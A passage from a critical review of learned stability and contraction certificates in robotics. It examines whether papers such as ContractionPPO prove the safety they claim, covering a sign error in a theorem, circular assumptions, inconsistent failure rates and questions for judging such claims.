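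*Learning Stability Certificate for Robotics in Real-World Environments* (Shen, 2025) makes a broader claim from weaker evidence. Its method fits a Lyapunov function to recorded trajectories without a detailed model of the robot, and it tolerates some violations of the stability condition because real data are noisy. Shen presents it as a method for "certifying the safety of robotic systems". A good fit is evidence that the robot was stable along the recorded trajectories, but it does not show whether the robot might hit someone.

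### Extending a component's guarantee to the whole system

The opening sentence of Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues' paper is defensible as written, since a guarantee can be crucial without being sufficient. They also use a separate module to avoid obstacles. A reader could still mistake the guarantee for one about the robot. They describe the velocity field as contracting, and that field does not include the motors, the gripper or the camera.

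In one version of their system, a vision network processes a picture of an object on a desk, and its output selects the motion for grasping it. Even if the velocity field is contracting for every fixed output of the vision network, the output can still be wrong. If the network locates the object 10 centimetres too far to the left, the hand converges to the wrong place from every starting position. The system as a whole can be stable when this happens, unlike the two contracting parts that diverge when connected.

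### What ContractionPPO proves

In *ContractionPPO*, Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to do a handstand on a moving platform. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and added a penalty for violating a contraction condition. They claim "formal, verifiable guarantees of stability/safety". In one figure caption, they write that the method "guarantees that the robot lie inside the circle", which has a radius of 0.8 metres.

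During training in simulation, a second network computes a metric from the robot's full state. The metric defines a squared distance V between the robot's state and a desired state, and a penalty applies when V does not fall fast enough. The real robot runs only the policy, so no program checks during operation whether V is falling fast enough.

The certificate is supposed to cover the simulated robot and policy together, without disturbances, in a region K that the robot explored during training. Zinage and colleagues assume that K is forward-invariant, and they acknowledge that the guarantee lapses if the robot leaves K. This assumption cannot support the claim about the circle. If K contains only positions inside the circle, the assumption already includes the conclusion. If K extends beyond the circle, the robot can leave the circle without leaving K.

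The penalty applies only at sampled states, and at each one it tests only the direction from the desired state to the actual one. Zinage and colleagues do not report how closely the samples cover K, how often the condition failed, or the contraction rate and metric limits they used. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) warns that a learned certificate may be invalid because the training loss does not enforce its conditions over the whole state space. Harapanahalli and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating bounds for entire boxes of states.

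Zinage and colleagues give a theorem meant to cover every state in K, but it contains a sign error. It adds up the largest possible sizes of the terms in the contraction inequality and subtracts the desired rate α. A negative result is supposed to show that the system is contracting. But α has a plus sign in the inequality, so the theorem should add it. As printed, the condition becomes easier to satisfy when the designer demands faster contraction.

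A one-dimensional system shows that the printed theorem is false. Let dx/dt = x − x³ on the interval from −2 to 2, with a constant metric of 1 and a policy that does nothing. No trajectory leaves the interval. The terms in the printed condition add up to 22, so it certifies contraction for any α above 22. But trajectories that start at 0.1 and −0.1 move apart, converging to 1 and −1.

Correcting the sign does not fix the theorem. The terms measure sizes, which are never negative, so their sum plus a positive α cannot be negative. A useful condition would have to distinguish effects that pull trajectories together from those that push them apart.

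The theorem that Zinage and colleagues call a "sim-to-real" guarantee has no term for differences between the simulator and the real robot. It also assumes smooth equations of motion, but the forces on a legged robot change abruptly when a foot touches or leaves the ground. Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey that a single smooth certificate often fails at such transitions.

The claim about position has a more basic problem. The system's state includes the robot's position on the platform, but the policy receives joint measurements but not that position. If two otherwise identical copies of the robot start 10 centimetres apart on a level, motionless platform, they make the same movements and stay 10 centimetres apart, so the system cannot be contracting. The platform in the experiments moved, which could make position matter, but the undisturbed equations behind the theorem do not include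 that movement. The policy may still keep the robot near its starting point by preventing drift.

### What would follow from a valid certificate

Zinage and colleagues also state a bound on the effect of disturbances, which could support a safety claim if the system really were contracting. Suppose that V falls at rate α, the disturbance is never larger than d, and the metric's upper limit is χ times its lower limit. Because V is a squared distance, the distance itself falls at only half the rate. A trajectory that starts on its reference then stays within 2d√χ/α of it. (The published formula uses the full rate for the distance and gives half this value.)

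With α = 1 and χ = 25, for example, the distance stays below 0.8 if d is at most 0.08. The designer would also have to prove that the reference trajectory stays at the centre of the circle and that the tube around it lies inside K.

### What the experiments measured

The experimental results are much better than the proof. Zinage and colleagues compared their policy with ordinary PPO and two other learned controllers, RMA and TumblerNet, over 2,500 episodes with different platform movements, but the failure rates in their results table differ from those in their text.

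| Method | Failure rate in the table | Failure rate in the text |
|---|---|---|
| ContractionPPO | 0% | 10% |
| RMA | 20% | 38% |
| Ordinary PPO | 99% | 89% |
| TumblerNet | 100% | 100% |
| ContractionPPO with a fixed metric | 100% | not given |

Both sets of figures favour ContractionPPO by a wide margin, but the difference between them matters for a safety claim. Zero failures in 2,500 independent episodes would put the true failure rate under the same conditions below about 0.12% with 95% confidence. A 10% failure rate would mean 250 failures in those 2,500 episodes.

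All the policies had the same reward function, so the contraction penalty is a plausible reason for the improvement over ordinary PPO. The researchers also limited how sensitive the policy network could be to its inputs, which may have contributed. The fixed-metric version failed, which suggests that learning the metric improved the policy, but a penalty can improve training without producing a valid certificate.

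The team also tested the real robot in a wind tunnel at four wind speeds from 4.8 to 9.6 metres per second, although its training had not included such winds. It stayed inside the circle at all four. This is useful evidence of robustness, but Zinage and colleagues do not report the number of trials at each speed, so it is hard to estimate how often the robot would fail.

### Papers that separate stability from safety

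Other researchers describe the limits of stability results more precisely. Zhang and colleagues write in their survey that contraction "typically addresses stability properties but not explicit state constraints". They rate the strength of guarantees from 1 to 5 and give a 3 to those based on stability or probability. They give a 5 only to methods that keep the system within a safe set or calculate which states it can reach.

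In *Contraction Actor-Critic*, Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2025) are similarly careful about performance. They write that a controller designed with a contraction metric "only ensures" that trajectories converge, and they use reinforcement learning to look for one that also performs well.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists stability and constraint satisfaction as separate benefits, both dependent on assumptions about the dynamics and the validity of the certificate. *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (2026) likewise associates Lyapunov functions with stability and barrier functions with safety.

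*Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning* (2025) applies this separation by training a robot's motion together with a stability certificate and a safety certificate. The method uses counterexamples to correct violations, then tests the certificates statistically, so the resulting guarantees are probabilistic.

A stability proof can also make a separate safety check easier. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) adds a collision filter to several kinds of learned motion, including one already proved exponentially stable. The filter calculates whether the robot will reach an obstacle. For the stable motion, the convergence rate determines how far ahead the filter must check. For example, if every trajectory is certain to be close to a safe target within ten seconds and to stay there, the filter doesn't need to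 check for collisions after that.

### Questions to ask about a safety claim

The gaps in these papers suggest six questions for anyone reading a claim that a stable or contracting system is safe:

- **Which object does the proof cover?** It may be a learned model, a controller, or a controller together with the machine.
- **In which region does the proof apply?** If it does not cover all states, something else has to keep trajectories inside the region.
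- **Which inputs and disturbances does it allow?** A proof for an undisturbed robot does not cover wind unless a further bound accounts for it.
- **What are the constants?** Without the contraction rate, the overshoot constant and a limit on disturbances, a reader cannot calculate how far the system might move.
- **Which property did the researchers prove, and for which hazard?** Convergence addresses instability, while a collision or an excessive force requires a constraint. A low penalty at sampled states proves neither.
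- **What did they assume about the plant?** Common assumptions include exact equations, smooth motion and a known limit on the model's error.

Applied to the caption about the handstand, these questions lead to a longer but more accurate statement. The original claim is that ContractionPPO "guarantees that the robot lie inside the circle". An accurate version would be:

*A policy trained with a contraction penalty failed in 0% of 2,500 test episodes according to the results table, or 10% according to the text, and kept a real robot within 0.8 metres of the circle's centre in wind-tunnel tests at up to 9.6 metres per second; there is no proof that the robot will always stay inside the circle.*
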